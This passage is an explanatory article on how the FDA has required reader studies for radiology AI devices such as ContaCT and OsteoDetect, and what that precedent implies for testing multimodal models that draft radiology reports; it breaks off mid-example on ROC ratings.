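# FDA reader studies for radiology AI as a precedent for testing general-purpose multimodal models before they draft reports

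## Radiology software, its regulator and the reader study

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, and since the mid-1990s companies have sold them software to help. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, decides which of these products may be sold. For some products, it has required a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same kind of cases with and without the software. Investigators score the answers against a reference standard, the best available determination of what each case shows. For other products, the FDA has accepted a test of the software alone.

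Most of this software does one narrow task, such as marking possible lung nodules. Multimodal AI models, which accept images as well as text, can attempt to describe the whole image in a radiology report. Some companies build products for this purpose, but a radiologist can also give an X-ray to a general-purpose commercial assistant and ask for a report. The history of reader studies is the closest precedent for deciding how much testing these models should undergo before they draft reports.

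### One chest X-ray, from request to signature

Suppose a doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a cough and a fever. The Royal College of Radiologists' *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025), a British standard for naming the steps, divides what follows into three stages. Before acquisition, staff check that the examination suits the clinical question, choose the imaging protocol and book the patient. During acquisition, a radiographer takes the image. After acquisition, a radiologist interprets the image and writes the report, which the College defines as a qualified person's formal account of the findings, the diagnosis where possible, and advice on what to do next. American hospitals use some different terms, such as "order" instead of "referral", but the sequence is much the same.

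After the X-ray is taken, it waits in a queue called the worklist until a radiologist reads it. Radiologists have conventionally read images in the order they arrive. The queue can be long. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* describes a single hospital whose radiologists reported 145,063 chest X-rays in twelve months, or about 400 a day. If our patient has a collapsed lung, the image may wait behind dozens of routine ones.

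Software can then act on the X-ray at several points. Triage software (CADt, in the FDA's abbreviation) analyses the image when it arrives and moves suspected emergencies up the queue. Detection software (CADe) marks places that may be abnormal once the radiologist has the image open. Diagnostic software (CADx) does more than mark them. In its 2022 guidance on submissions for detection software, the FDA gives the example of a program that finds lung nodules on a CT scan and gives the probability that each is malignant. Drafting software writes the text of the report.

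Reordering the worklist doesn't change how the radiologist reads images or writes reports. A mark or a score affects what the radiologist thinks about one spot, but the radiologist still writes the report. A draft covers everything, including things nobody would think of marking on an image, such as a heart of normal size, so the radiologist must check claims of absence as well as claims of presence. Louis Blankemeier, head of the report-drafting company Cognita, told Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, that the work shifts from dictating a full report to checking and editing one, and called this "a very challenging problem" given how long some reports are.

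A radiologist signs the final report, regardless of who or what wrote the first version. In its practice parameter on communicating findings, the American College of Radiology (ACR) classifies the preliminary report as a communication other than the final report.

### What the FDA regulates, and how a product reaches the market

The FDA regulates medical devices, including tongue depressors, pacemakers and a lot of software. What a product is for matters more than what it is made of. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives a scalpel as an example. A scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, and adding "for making incisions in the cornea" to the label gives it a narrower indication. A device's intended use, indications and risk determine which of three classes it belongs to.

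Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, carry the least risk, and the FDA applies only general controls to them. Makers must register, follow good manufacturing practice, label the product properly and report harm. Class II devices carry moderate risk and must also meet special controls, requirements the FDA writes for one type of device. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, these can include performance standards, special labelling, surveillance after sale, and data that the maker must supply before sale. A reader study can become a legal condition of selling a whole type of product through that data requirement. Class III devices sustain life, are implanted or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

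Three main routes lead to the market, and they differ in what the maker has to prove.

Most class II devices take the 510(k) route, named after the section of the law that created it. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before marketing the device and shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a legally marketed device used for comparison. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the statutory test in full. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also either have the same technological characteristics or, if they differ, be supported by information showing that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

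Because this standard is comparative, the FDA relies in part on its earlier judgement that the predicate was safe and effective, and it asks for more evidence as the differences between the two devices grow. The predicate may itself have been cleared through a 510(k). A product cleared this year can therefore rely on one from five years ago, which relied on an earlier one, and the strength of the case for the new product depends partly on how the first device in the chain was tested.

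A device with no predicate falls into class III automatically, whatever its risk. Through the De Novo route, the maker of such a device can ask the FDA to move it to a lower class if its risk is low or moderate. The FDA grants the request if general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The grant creates a new device type, and according to slides that the FDA prepared for device makers, the product can then serve as a predicate for later ones. The first company to win a grant for a device type therefore sets much of the standard for those that follow.

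Premarket approval, or PMA, is the route for class III. It involves no comparison. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence that this particular device is safe and effective for its intended use. (Strictly speaking, the FDA "clears" a 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a PMA. News stories tend to call all three approval.)

Radiology AI has come to market almost entirely through the 510(k) route. In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) counted 950 AI devices across all medical fields up to June 2024, of which 924 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and 4 through PMA. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a later count, up to December 2025, of 1,430 devices, of which 1,376 came through 510(k) and 1,094 were for radiology. Every PMA needs clinical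 evidence, but according to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, only "some 510(k)s and De Novo Classification Requests" do. Whether a 510(k) radiology product had to be tested with doctors therefore depends on what the software does.

### Testing the software, and testing the doctor who uses it

An invented example with 100 chest X-rays shows how the two kinds of test differ. Follow-up CT scans, the reference standard, show that 20 of the patients have a lung nodule and 80 do not. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader or software sorts these cases. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a nodule who are marked positive, and specificity is the share of patients without one who are marked negative.

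In a standalone test, the maker runs the software on all 100 images with no clinician involved and compares its output with the reference standard. Say the software marks a nodule in 18 of the 20 patients who have one, and wrongly marks something in 16 of the 80 who do not. Its sensitivity is 18/20, or 90%. It leaves the other 64 patients without a nodule unmarked, so its specificity is 64/80, or 80%. The test measures only the program's performance. It is fairly cheap, and the maker can repeat it whenever the software changes.

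In a reader study, radiologists interpret the same cases with and without the software. For example, a radiologist might find 14 of 20 nodules and raise 8 false alarms when working alone, and find 16 and raise 12 when using the software.

| Who interprets | Nodules found, of 20 | Sensitivity | Healthy patients passed, of 80 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 18 | 90% | 64 | 80% |
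| Radiologist alone | 14 | 70% | 72 | 90% |
| Radiologist with software | 16 | 80% | 68 | 85% |

The third row can't be calculated from the first two. The software missed only two nodules, but the radiologist using it missed four, so the radiologist must have dismissed at least two correct marks. False alarms also rose, presumably because the radiologist found some of the wrong marks convincing. A different radiologist might have ignored every mark or accepted them all. This is why the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on reader studies for detection software, recommends a multiple-reader, multiple-case (MRMC) design. Several clinicians read many cases with and without the software, and the analysis allows for variation among readers and cases so that the result generalises beyond the people and images in the study.

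Even a good reader study is an experiment, usually done in a laboratory on old cases. Makers commonly enrich the set with diseased cases, since a realistic sample would contain very few, and the FDA warns that enrichment will probably make readers behave differently than in the clinic. Enrichment also changes the ratio of extra nodules found to extra false alarms. In the example, one patient in five has a nodule, and the software helps the radiologist find two more nodules but adds four false alarms. Suppose that in practice one patient in a hundred has a nodule and, generously, that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Among 1,000 patients, the radiologist using the software then finds one more nodule and raises about 50 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a missed nodule is and how much a false alarm harms the patient. A trial in live clinical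 conditions would avoid the artificial mix of cases, but it may need an impractical number of patients if the disease is rare.

### Three things that go by the name of radiology AI

The term "foundation model" causes much confusion about the newest products. It means a model that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. The term describes how a product works inside, so a buyer or regulator cannot tell from it what the product is for.

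In September 2026 DeepHealth announced a 510(k) clearance for Chest XRay, a narrow device with a foundation model inside. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the model was trained on large volumes of chest X-rays and that the company expects to build further capabilities on it. The cleared product detects and locates four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the centre of the chest and around the roots of the lungs, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs. It is a CADe device, and an investigator can test it as one because the four categories determine what counts as a hit or a miss.

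A drafting device is a product built and intended to turn an image into a preliminary report, which a radiologist then edits and signs. Aidoc, a radiology AI company, is developing one that would write up more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Harrison.ai says its system takes in the current image, relevant earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports (press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting*, 2026). Both products have "breakthrough" designations, which bring closer contact with the FDA during development but no permission to sell. When Palmer surveyed the field in June 2026, the FDA had authorised none of these tools, and radiology practices were using them only in research studies supervised by ethics boards. Harrison.ai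 still described its tool as investigational in late November.

Presto, a tool on sale since June 2026, is a borderline case in this category. It produces draft reports, but composes them from findings that other AI models, chosen by the radiology practice, have extracted from the images. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes it as inserting those findings into each radiologist's existing templates. The drafting devices from Aidoc and Harrison.ai, by contrast, each interpret the images and write the draft in a single product.

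A general-purpose model is a multimodal model that its maker offers for open-ended use, such as ChatGPT. It may well use the same sort of technology as the other two, but nobody has written down which findings it covers, which patients it suits or what the radiologist should do with its answer. The user decides all of that in the prompt and can change it for the next patient. DeepHealth's clearance is therefore no evidence about such an assistant, because the FDA judged a claim about four categories of finding, not foundation models in general. A good result for a drafting device would not transfer either, because it would apply only to that product, with its own training, inputs and instructions.

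The table above supports requiring a general-purpose model to pass a reader study before anyone uses it to draft radiology reports. Patients receive the report that the radiologist signs, and only an experiment that includes radiologists can measure how a model's draft changes that report. But such a study would be hard to design. DeepHealth's investigators knew what to count before they began, while anyone testing a general-purpose model would first have to choose the images, the findings, the prompt and the model version, and the next user could change any of them.

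## Which kinds of radiology software needed a reader study

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, classify radiology software by function, and five of the types are relevant here. All five are class II, so the maker of a new product normally needs 510(k) clearance and must meet the special controls for its type.

| Regulation | What the software does | What the special controls centre on | Must readers improve? |
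|---|---|---|---|
| 892.2050, image processing | Displays, enhances, outlines or measures | Technical standards for images | No |
| 892.2060, CADx | Characterises lesions that may be cancer | Reader performance and standalone accuracy | Yes |
| 892.2070, CADe | Marks possible abnormalities | Reader performance and standalone accuracy | Yes |
| 892.2080, CADt | Alerts clinicians to urgent images | Effective triage and standalone accuracy | No |
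| 892.2090, CADe/x | Finds, locates and characterises specific findings | Reader performance and standalone accuracy | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column means the maker must show that clinicians perform better with the software than without it. A reader study is the obvious way to do that, although two of the regulations allow other tests. The FDA added these requirements over more than twenty years, often in response to a single product.

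### Image processing and ImageChecker, 1998

The image-processing regulation, which dates from April 1998, covers software that helps a trained practitioner view or measure an image, for example by outlining an organ, aligning an MRI scan with a CT scan or tracking a measurement over time. Its special controls are three voluntary technical standards for image files and displays, none of which includes a test of accuracy. Makers usually test accuracy anyway. Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* (2025), a consultancy's reading of 26 recent clearances, describes makers comparing their software's measurements with those of experts or with objects of known size, and running a clinical study only where the claim requires one.

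In June 2026 the FDA added a neighbouring device type, 892.2055, for machine-learning software that measures images and has a predetermined change control plan (a plan the FDA authorises in advance for modifying a device without a new submission). The special controls for this type require accuracy tests on independent data, but not a reader study.

Software that looks for disease began under much heavier regulation. On 26 June 1998 the FDA approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms for the radiologist to look at again. It had no predicate and fell into class III. Congress had created the De Novo route only the year before, and R2 went through premarket approval. Makers of later mammography detection software had to do the same for more than two decades.

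The FDA put programs that mark colon polyps or lung nodules on CT scans into class II under the image-processing regulation. A company could therefore need only a 510(k) for software that marks lung nodules, but a PMA for software that marks breast lumps.

### QuantX and ContaCT, 2017 to 2018

In July 2017 the FDA granted a De Novo request for QuantX, software that helps radiologists judge whether a lesion on a breast MRI scan is malignant. The decision created a device type, now regulated under 21 CFR 892.2060, for software that gives clinicians information about a lesion but leaves the diagnosis to them. The maker must demonstrate that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population" when clinicians follow the instructions, and the regulation offers no alternative to this requirement. The maker must also report the software's standalone results and include enough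 cases from important subgroups, such as different disease stages or scanners, to estimate performance in each.

The FDA reached a different answer for ContaCT, which it authorised on 13 February 2018. ContaCT, made by Viz.ai, checks CT angiograms (scans of the brain's blood vessels) for a blocked large artery, a common cause of acute stroke. It measures how far the contrast dye extends along the large vessels. If the dye-filled stretch is shorter than 60 mm, ContaCT sends an alert and a compressed preview of the scan to a stroke specialist's phone. The FDA stressed when it announced the decision that the specialist still has to examine the full images on a clinical workstation.

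Viz.ai did no reader study. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics republishes, explains that the device has no diagnostic output apart from the alert. According to the summary, if the software correctly detects a blockage, the specialist gets involved sooner. If it misses one, it sends no alert, and a radiologist reads the scan as usual. A false alert takes a little of the specialist's time, and a correct negative changes nothing. By this reasoning, even a miss leaves the patient no worse off than without the software, so Viz.ai only had to show that the alerts were fairly accurate and came early.

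Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 angiograms from two American sites, about half of which showed a blockage. Neuroradiologists set the reference standard, with an additional one deciding disagreements. Sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity 89.6%, so the software missed roughly one in eight blockages and raised a false alert for about one in ten patients without a blockage. For 44 of the blockages the software detected, Viz.ai also compared the time of the alert with when the specialist was notified in ordinary care. Innolitics gives the averages as 7.3 minutes after the scan for ContaCT and 58.7 minutes for ordinary care. The alert came first in 42 of the 44 cases.

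These are large time savings, but the average includes only the 44 patients for whom the software worked and excludes everyone whose blockage it missed. It also measures only the time to notification, not how soon treatment began or how patients fared.

The terms of ContaCT's authorization became regulation 892.2080, which covers triage devices. The maker must show "effective triage" (the regulation's example is a shorter time to review) and report standalone performance. Because this evidence is lighter, the regulation limits what the device can do. It may not mark or highlight a location on the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and ordinary care must continue alongside it.

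### The OsteoDetect reader study

A few months later, in May 2018, the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, which checks adult X-rays for fractures of the distal radius, the wrist end of a forearm bone. The software draws a box around any fracture it finds and labels the X-ray to show whether it detected one. Its maker, Imagen Technologies, intended it for emergency doctors, family doctors and other clinicians as well as radiologists.

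Imagen first tested OsteoDetect alone on 1,000 images, where it reached a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 90.2%, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics republishes. It then ran a reader study with 200 cases, 44.5% of which had a fracture. The 24 readers were radiologists, orthopaedic surgeons, emergency physicians, emergency physician assistants, internists and family doctors, four of each. Every reader interpreted every case once with the software and once without it, at least a month apart so that memories of the first reading could fade. For each case, they said whether there was a fracture and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. The reference standard was the majority opinion of three orthopaedic hand surgeons.

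| | Without OsteoDetect | With OsteoDetect |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.840 | 0.889 |
| Sensitivity | 74.7% | 80.3% |
| Specificity | 88.9% | 91.4% |
| Fractures found, of 2,136 readings | 1,596 | 1,715 |
| False alarms, of 2,664 readings | 296 | 228 |

The study's main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a case with a fracture above a case without one. AUC rose by 0.049 with the software (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.080). The last two rows add up the results for all 24 readers. With the software, they found 119 more fractures and raised 68 fewer false alarms, so they did not gain sensitivity simply by calling more cases positive. Every type of reader improved on average.

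The readers using the software still found a much smaller share of fractures than the software did alone. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Imagen scored the software on single images and the readers on whole cases, but the gap suggests that readers overruled or ignored many correct marks. The standalone result would have been a poor guide to how much the software helped readers. The FDA wrote in its announcement that both studies showed an improvement in readers' performance, but readers used the software in only one of them.

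The FDA also listed the risk that users might rely too heavily on the absence of a mark from OsteoDetect, not look closely enough at the original X-ray, and miss a fracture they would have found without the software. This risk had played no part in the reasoning about ContaCT.

OsteoDetect's device type, 892.2090, covers software that detects, locates and characterises fractures, lesions or other disease-specific findings. The FDA didn't publish the regulation until June 2025. It requires makers to show that clinicians detect or diagnose better with the software. Those clinicians must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience, so a maker that sells to family doctors can't test only on specialists.

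### Mammography software moves to class II, 2020

By this time the FDA's treatment of mammography software looked inconsistent with its treatment of other radiology software. The agency had been discussing detection software with its outside advisers since 2008, and in June 2018 it proposed moving four kinds from class III to class II: software that detects breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on X-rays. It received two comments on the proposal and published the final order in the Federal Register on 22 January 2020, alongside the regulations that codified the terms for QuantX and ContaCT. Ridley, in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*, noted that the order left out diagnostic and triage software because the FDA had already dealt with both.

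The FDA's case rested partly on a quiet safety record. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that since the first approval in June 1998 the agency had counted three recalls, none in the most serious category, and one medical device report. That is good evidence that the software rarely malfunctioned, but much weaker evidence that it was harmless. A radiologist who misses a cancer because the software left it unmarked may never learn of the error, and would have little reason to report the software if they did. (How mammography software affected care after approval is a separate and less reassuring story.)

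Under the new regulation, 892.2070, makers no longer needed a PMA, but the special controls required test results showing that the device improves reader performance. The regulation covers software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image, and it excludes software that triages patients or recommends a diagnosis. It lists reader studies, standalone tests and side-by-side comparisons as possible forms of testing, depending on the device, so makers have some choice in how they show the improvement. The regulation for OsteoDetect's type of device contains nearly the same list.

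### When a new device could skip the reader study

The FDA's guidance explains how a test without readers might be enough. Its guidance on reader studies, which covers 892.2070, refers makers to companion guidance on 510(k) submissions for detection software. There the FDA says that a maker may not need a new reader study if it can run the new device and its predicate on the same cases and score them in the same way. The new device must then do better on at least one of these measures:

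- It finds more of the abnormalities, with no more false marks.
- It makes fewer false marks and finds at least as many abnormalities.
- It has a better free-response curve, which plots sensitivity against the average number of false marks per case.

Its marks, right and wrong, must also fall in much the same places as the predicate's and cover similar areas.

The earlier example of 20 lung nodules shows why the condition about places matters. The radiologist working alone found 14 nodules and missed six, and the software marked 18. Suppose an old version of the software marked all six nodules the radiologist missed. A new version could also mark 18 of the 20 but miss two of those six. Both versions would have a sensitivity of 90%, but the new one could alert the radiologist to only four overlooked nodules instead of six.

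In practice this exemption mostly helps companies that update their own products, because a company seldom has access to a competitor's software. The FDA tells makers to expect a reader study if a direct comparison is impossible, the intended use changes or the technology differs substantially. Its examples include software that places marks in substantially different locations, worse standalone results, and a switch from scanned film to digital X-rays that raises clinical concerns. A maker that needs a study can compare readers using the new device with readers using the predicate or with unaided readers. If it chooses unaided readers, it must show a statistically significant gain and compare that gain with the one reported for the predicate.

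The reasoning is sensible for a single update. Readers have already benefited from marks like these, and slightly better marks in the same places should not hurt them. The reasoning is weaker for a series of updates. Each version can resemble the one before, yet the fifth may differ noticeably from the first, which may be the only version doctors tested. Repeated tests on the same images also let developers tune the software to those images, intentionally or not, so the FDA discourages makers from reusing test cases.

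The fracture software OsteoDetect covered one bone. A later program, FractureDetect, looks for fractures throughout the musculoskeletal system, and Innolitics' *FractureDetect (FX)* describes a new reader study for this wider use, with 24 readers and 175 cases. By contrast, in October 2022 the FDA cleared a changed version of the stroke software ContaCT, by then called Viz LVO, for which the submission contained tests of the software changes and no clinical data, according to Innolitics' summary.

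Harrison.ai, one of the companies developing a drafting device, has petitioned the FDA to go further and let established makers launch some new devices without a 510(k). The FDA (2025) published the petition for comment that December. The exemption would cover CADx, CADe, triage (CADt) and combined devices. A maker with one clearance for a CADx, CADe or combined device could add products of any of those three types, but it would need an earlier triage clearance to add a triage device. It would also have to monitor its products after sale and train users.

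Under an exemption from premarket review, the special controls would still require manufacturers to show better reader performance, but the FDA would no longer check the evidence before sale. When considering such exemptions, the agency looks at, among other factors, whether users would readily notice a harmful change in the device. Users of detection software often wouldn't; a missed nodule, for example, may only be discovered at a later scan. As of August 2026, the published regulations contained no such exemption.

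### Why some software needed readers

The evidence the FDA requires depends fairly consistently on the function the maker claims and on how the clinician is supposed to rely on the output. If the software produces a measurement, the maker can check it against a better measurement. If it only flags a scan for earlier review, testing its accuracy and speed covers most of what matters. If it gives the clinician an interpretation of the image, its effect depends on whether the clinician believes it, so the maker has to test the software and the clinician together.

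Some cases fit this rule badly. Software that marks nodules on a lung CT scan influences the radiologist in the same way as software that marks lumps on a mammogram, but only the mammogram software falls under a regulation that requires better reader performance. For the lung CT software, that expectation comes from guidance, which does not bind makers. The FDA's 2022 guidance also gives nodule detection on X-rays as an example of CADe under the image-processing regulation, although 892.2070 lists that function too. The history of each product type explains these inconsistencies better than any difference in how doctors use the marks.

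The FDA does not treat software that measures an already identified tumour as detection software, so the maker doesn't have to show that it improves radiologists' readings. But the size of a tumour can decide whether a patient continues a treatment, and a busy radiologist may be less likely to repeat a measurement than to question a mark made by detection software. The best defence of the lighter requirement is that when the radiologist simply copies the number into the report, the reported measurement is about as accurate as the software. That defence fails where the radiologist is expected to catch bad measurements, because nobody has tested whether they do.

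Stroke alerts are the hardest case for the rule because the FDA set the evidence for ContaCT by the reliance that Viz.ai claimed, and doctors may rely on the alerts in other ways. ContaCT officially gives no diagnosis, but a specialist who receives an alert knows which disease the software has flagged before opening the scan. A doctor who has come to expect alerts may also take their absence as reassurance. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists the use of alerts for primary interpretation, or as an aid to diagnosis, among the risks of the device type, and prescribes design testing and labelling as the remedy. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, reminded them that these devices provide no diagnostic information, which suggests that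 some were not following the label.

Reader studies matter most where software and a clinician share the judgement, so they would be of little use for programs that declare some scans normal without a clinician reading them. The FDA's 510(k) guidance mentions such programs and calls them "computer-triage" devices, which is confusing because 892.2080 forbids triage software from taking cases out of the queue. The software's errors would directly affect care, so a large standalone test would be more informative.

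### Where a drafted report would fall

A drafted radiology report combines nearly all of these functions. It may give a nodule's size, location and likely nature and recommend follow-up, and none of the five regulations was written for that combination. The CADx regulation covers only lesions that may be cancer. The CADe regulation excludes software that recommends a diagnosis. The triage regulation does not allow software to direct the user to a location on the image, which a draft does in words whenever it mentions a nodule in the right upper lobe.

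The combined type, 892.2090, comes closest to covering a draft report, since it includes the presence, location and characteristics of disease-specific findings. A maker could try to present a draft as a long list of such findings. Aidoc's planned product, with more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray, would then need enough cases and readers to support each one. But the list would leave out general statements, such as that the bones look normal. A new device type, created through the De Novo route with its own special controls, seems a better fit.

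A model that drafts reports would probably need a reader study under this rule, whatever its legal category. OsteoDetect could make only one negative claim about each image, that it had detected no wrist fracture, and the FDA considered over-reliance on that claim a risk. A draft report on a normal chest X-ray consists largely of negative claims. The radiologist also reads them as finished sentences, ready to sign, and might accept them more easily than a label on an image.

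A company whose tool, like Presto, writes up findings from other models could argue with some justification that the tool only does clerical work. If the FDA cleared each of those models on a reader study, radiologists have already shown that they can use the findings well. But in those studies, they saw the findings as marks or scores on an image and wrote the report themselves. The studies did not measure whether radiologists check a finding as carefully when it appears in a draft.

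The wording of the existing rules would also need to change, because a drafting device may be meant to save time more than to improve accuracy. Under 892.2060, 892.2070 and 892.2090, the maker must show that readers perform better with the device. A tool that let radiologists write equally good reports in half the time would fail that test, though it could still be worth having. A fairer rule would still require a reader study, but the maker would have to show only that the signed reports are no less accurate than those radiologists write unaided, with the time saved measured separately.

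The rule starts from the function that the maker claims, so it is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant, whose function the radiologist chooses. No maker has made a claim that would oblige it to run a reader study, though the case for testing the assistant's drafts with readers is as strong as for a dedicated product.

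## How a reader study is designed and analysed

The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical performance assessment gives the fullest public instructions for running a reader study. It formally excludes diagnostic, triage and combined devices, but researchers cite it in journal papers as well as in submissions. For example, suppose a company has built software that marks possible nodules on chest X-rays and wants to show that radiologists are better at finding nodules when they use it.

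### Field test, enriched study or stress test

The company first has to decide whether to run a field test, in which radiologists use the software in actual clinical conditions. Ideally, patients are randomly assigned to have their images read with or without it. Some makers do run such tests. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites prospective trials of software that assists with colonoscopy.

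A reader study of a rare disease would need a very large sample if it recruited patients at the disease's natural rate. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 461,818 women, of whom 6.2 per 1,000 were found to have breast cancer. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a laboratory study in Singapore, used 500 cases, half of them malignant. At the screening rate, investigators would have to recruit about 40,000 women to collect those 250 cancers.

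Most companies run an enriched retrospective study, which uses existing images. A stress test is an enriched study with an extra share of difficult cases, such as small polyps when the software is meant to mark polyps of every size. If the software helps most with difficult cases, a stress test can reveal the benefit with fewer images, but it will also overstate the benefit for an ordinary patient. The FDA allows companies to pick cases that are hard for clinicians. It advises against picking them by how the device performs, which would let a company fill the study with cases its software handles well.

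The FDA calls the effect of enrichment on readers' behaviour context bias. *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, by Gallas, Chen and colleagues, measured this effect in five reader studies that compared digital mammograms with film. Each study had 20 radiologists, and the share of cases with cancer ranged from about 11% to 46%. In the three studies with a fairly ordinary mix of healthy women, sensitivity on digital mammograms rose from 68% to 75% as cancer became more common, while specificity fell from 61% to 53%. AUC stayed between 0.70 and 0.72 in those studies, but fell to about 0.64 in the other two, where nearly all the healthy women had mammograms that had looked suspicious when first read.

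Readers' sensitivity in an enriched study is therefore a poor estimate of their sensitivity at work. The difference between reading with and without the software is more reliable because enrichment affects both, and Petrick and colleagues describe measuring that difference as the purpose of the design. The difference may still not match the result of a field test. Five reader studies used mammograms from a trial of 49,528 women in which digital images had clearly outperformed film for women with dense breasts, and none of them reproduced that result. Gallas and colleagues attribute this to differences in image processing and statistical method.

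Investigators sometimes try to limit context bias by telling readers little about the case mix. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, readers were told that the set contained extra cancers but not what percentage. There seems to have been little evidence that this works. *Systematic review: bias in imaging studies* (2012), which covered literature up to March 2010, found no research on concealing prevalence from readers.

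### Readers, cases and the truth about each case

The FDA uses the term selection bias when a study's readers or patients are unrepresentative, for example when all the readers are chest specialists from one teaching hospital. Taking every eligible case in sequence from several hospitals reduces this bias. Spectrum bias is a form of selection bias in which a whole group is missing, such as patients with early disease. The company can avoid it by checking in advance that each important group is included. The test cases must not include any from the set the company used to develop the software.

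Readers also need practice with the software and the rating scale before the study begins, or their results on the first few dozen cases will partly reflect how fast they learn. The practice cases must not appear in the test. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the vendor gave readers a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases, each showing the AI's decision and the right answer. All 100 came from a screening centre that had no part in the study.

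Next the company needs a reference standard. The FDA's list of possible sources includes biopsies and other established tests, follow-up examinations, the output of another device and the opinion of expert clinicians. Each can be wrong, which produces imperfect reference standard bias. For example, a patient whose first X-ray looked clear may have a small nodule that nobody followed up. If a radiologist spots it in the study, the finding will count as a false alarm instead of a hit. Restricting the analysis to patients with a definitive result causes what the FDA calls verification bias. Doctors mostly biopsy patients who already look ill, so the restriction would remove many of the ordinary healthy cases.

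Experts who decide the truth for a study can't also serve as its readers, because they would be scored partly against their own judgments. Experts also disagree with each other. In *Clinical Performance Assessments*, a talk at the consultancy Innolitics, Ulrich (2024) describes one way to handle disagreement over the outlines of lesions. Less senior annotators draw the outlines, experienced radiologists correct them, and a further expert settles any remaining conflicts. In the same talk, David Giese, a partner at the firm, recalled that the FDA had rejected a submission because the experts' opinions varied too much for the agency to interpret the data, even though it accepted their qualifications.

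### The control arm and the order of reading

The usual control is unaided reading. For software meant to act as a second reader, after the radiologist has finished, the FDA also accepts double reading by two clinicians. This is a tougher comparison because the second clinician may also catch missed nodules. Whatever the control, readers should work the same way in both arms and see cases from the same population, preferably the same cases.

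In a sequential study, one of two common ways to schedule the readings, the radiologist reads an X-ray unaided and records an answer, then immediately sees the software's marks and may revise it. This design suits software intended as a second reader. Because both answers come from the same person within minutes, they differ little by chance. But the second answer also benefits from extra time with the image, and a radiologist who knows that help is coming may be less thorough at first. To discourage this, the FDA suggests ending a random selection of cases after the unaided reading and revealing which ones only once the radiologist has answered.

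Software that shows its marks from the start calls for a crossover study. The investigators divide the cases at random into two groups and hold two sessions:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays in group A | Without software | With software |
| X-rays in group B | With software | Without software |

If readers are tired in one session or improve with practice, both arms are affected equally. However, the results vary more at random, because people read differently from day to day. Ulrich mentions an earlier study in which every reader worked without the device in the first session and with it in the second. The FDA has recently objected to that arrangement. It saves a lot of bookkeeping, but anything readers gained from experience between the sessions would count in the device's favour.

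The break between sessions guards against reading-order bias, which occurs when readers are influenced by cases they remember. The FDA recommends at least four weeks and asks makers that choose a different gap for supporting data. The evidence for four weeks in particular is thin, so the figure looks more like a sensible convention than a measured threshold. The *Systematic review* found no sign that recall or the length of the break affected results, although few studies had examined this. *Bringing light to the reading room* left more than six months between sessions, citing a 2011 experiment in which radiologists recognised images they had recently seen. The two findings are compatible, since a reader can recognise an image without remembering what they said about it.

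Randomising the order of cases and readers addresses most of the remaining problems. However the readings are scheduled, the study still differs from clinical practice because the readers know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers.

### From ratings to an ROC curve

Readers typically give both a yes-or-no decision and a rating, as they did for OsteoDetect. The rule for scoring these answers can change the result. Suppose a patient has a nodule in the right lung, but the radiologist calls the X-ray abnormal because of a harmless shadow in the left. This counts as a hit if the study scores whole patients, but as a miss and a false alarm if it scores locations. The company should therefore settle the rule before the study starts, including how closely a reader's mark must match the true position, so that it can't try several rules and report the most flattering result.

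The ratings are there because sensitivity and specificity mix up skill with caution. Take one radiologist and seven patients. Three have a nodule, and the radiologist rates them 90, 60 and 30. Four are healthy, with ratings of 70, 40, 20 and 10. The results depend on where the line between positive and negative falls:

| Call the X-ray positive at a rating of | Nodules found, of 3 | False alarms, of 4 |
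|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 1 | 0 |
| 50 or more | 2 | 1 |
| 25 or more | 3 | 2 |

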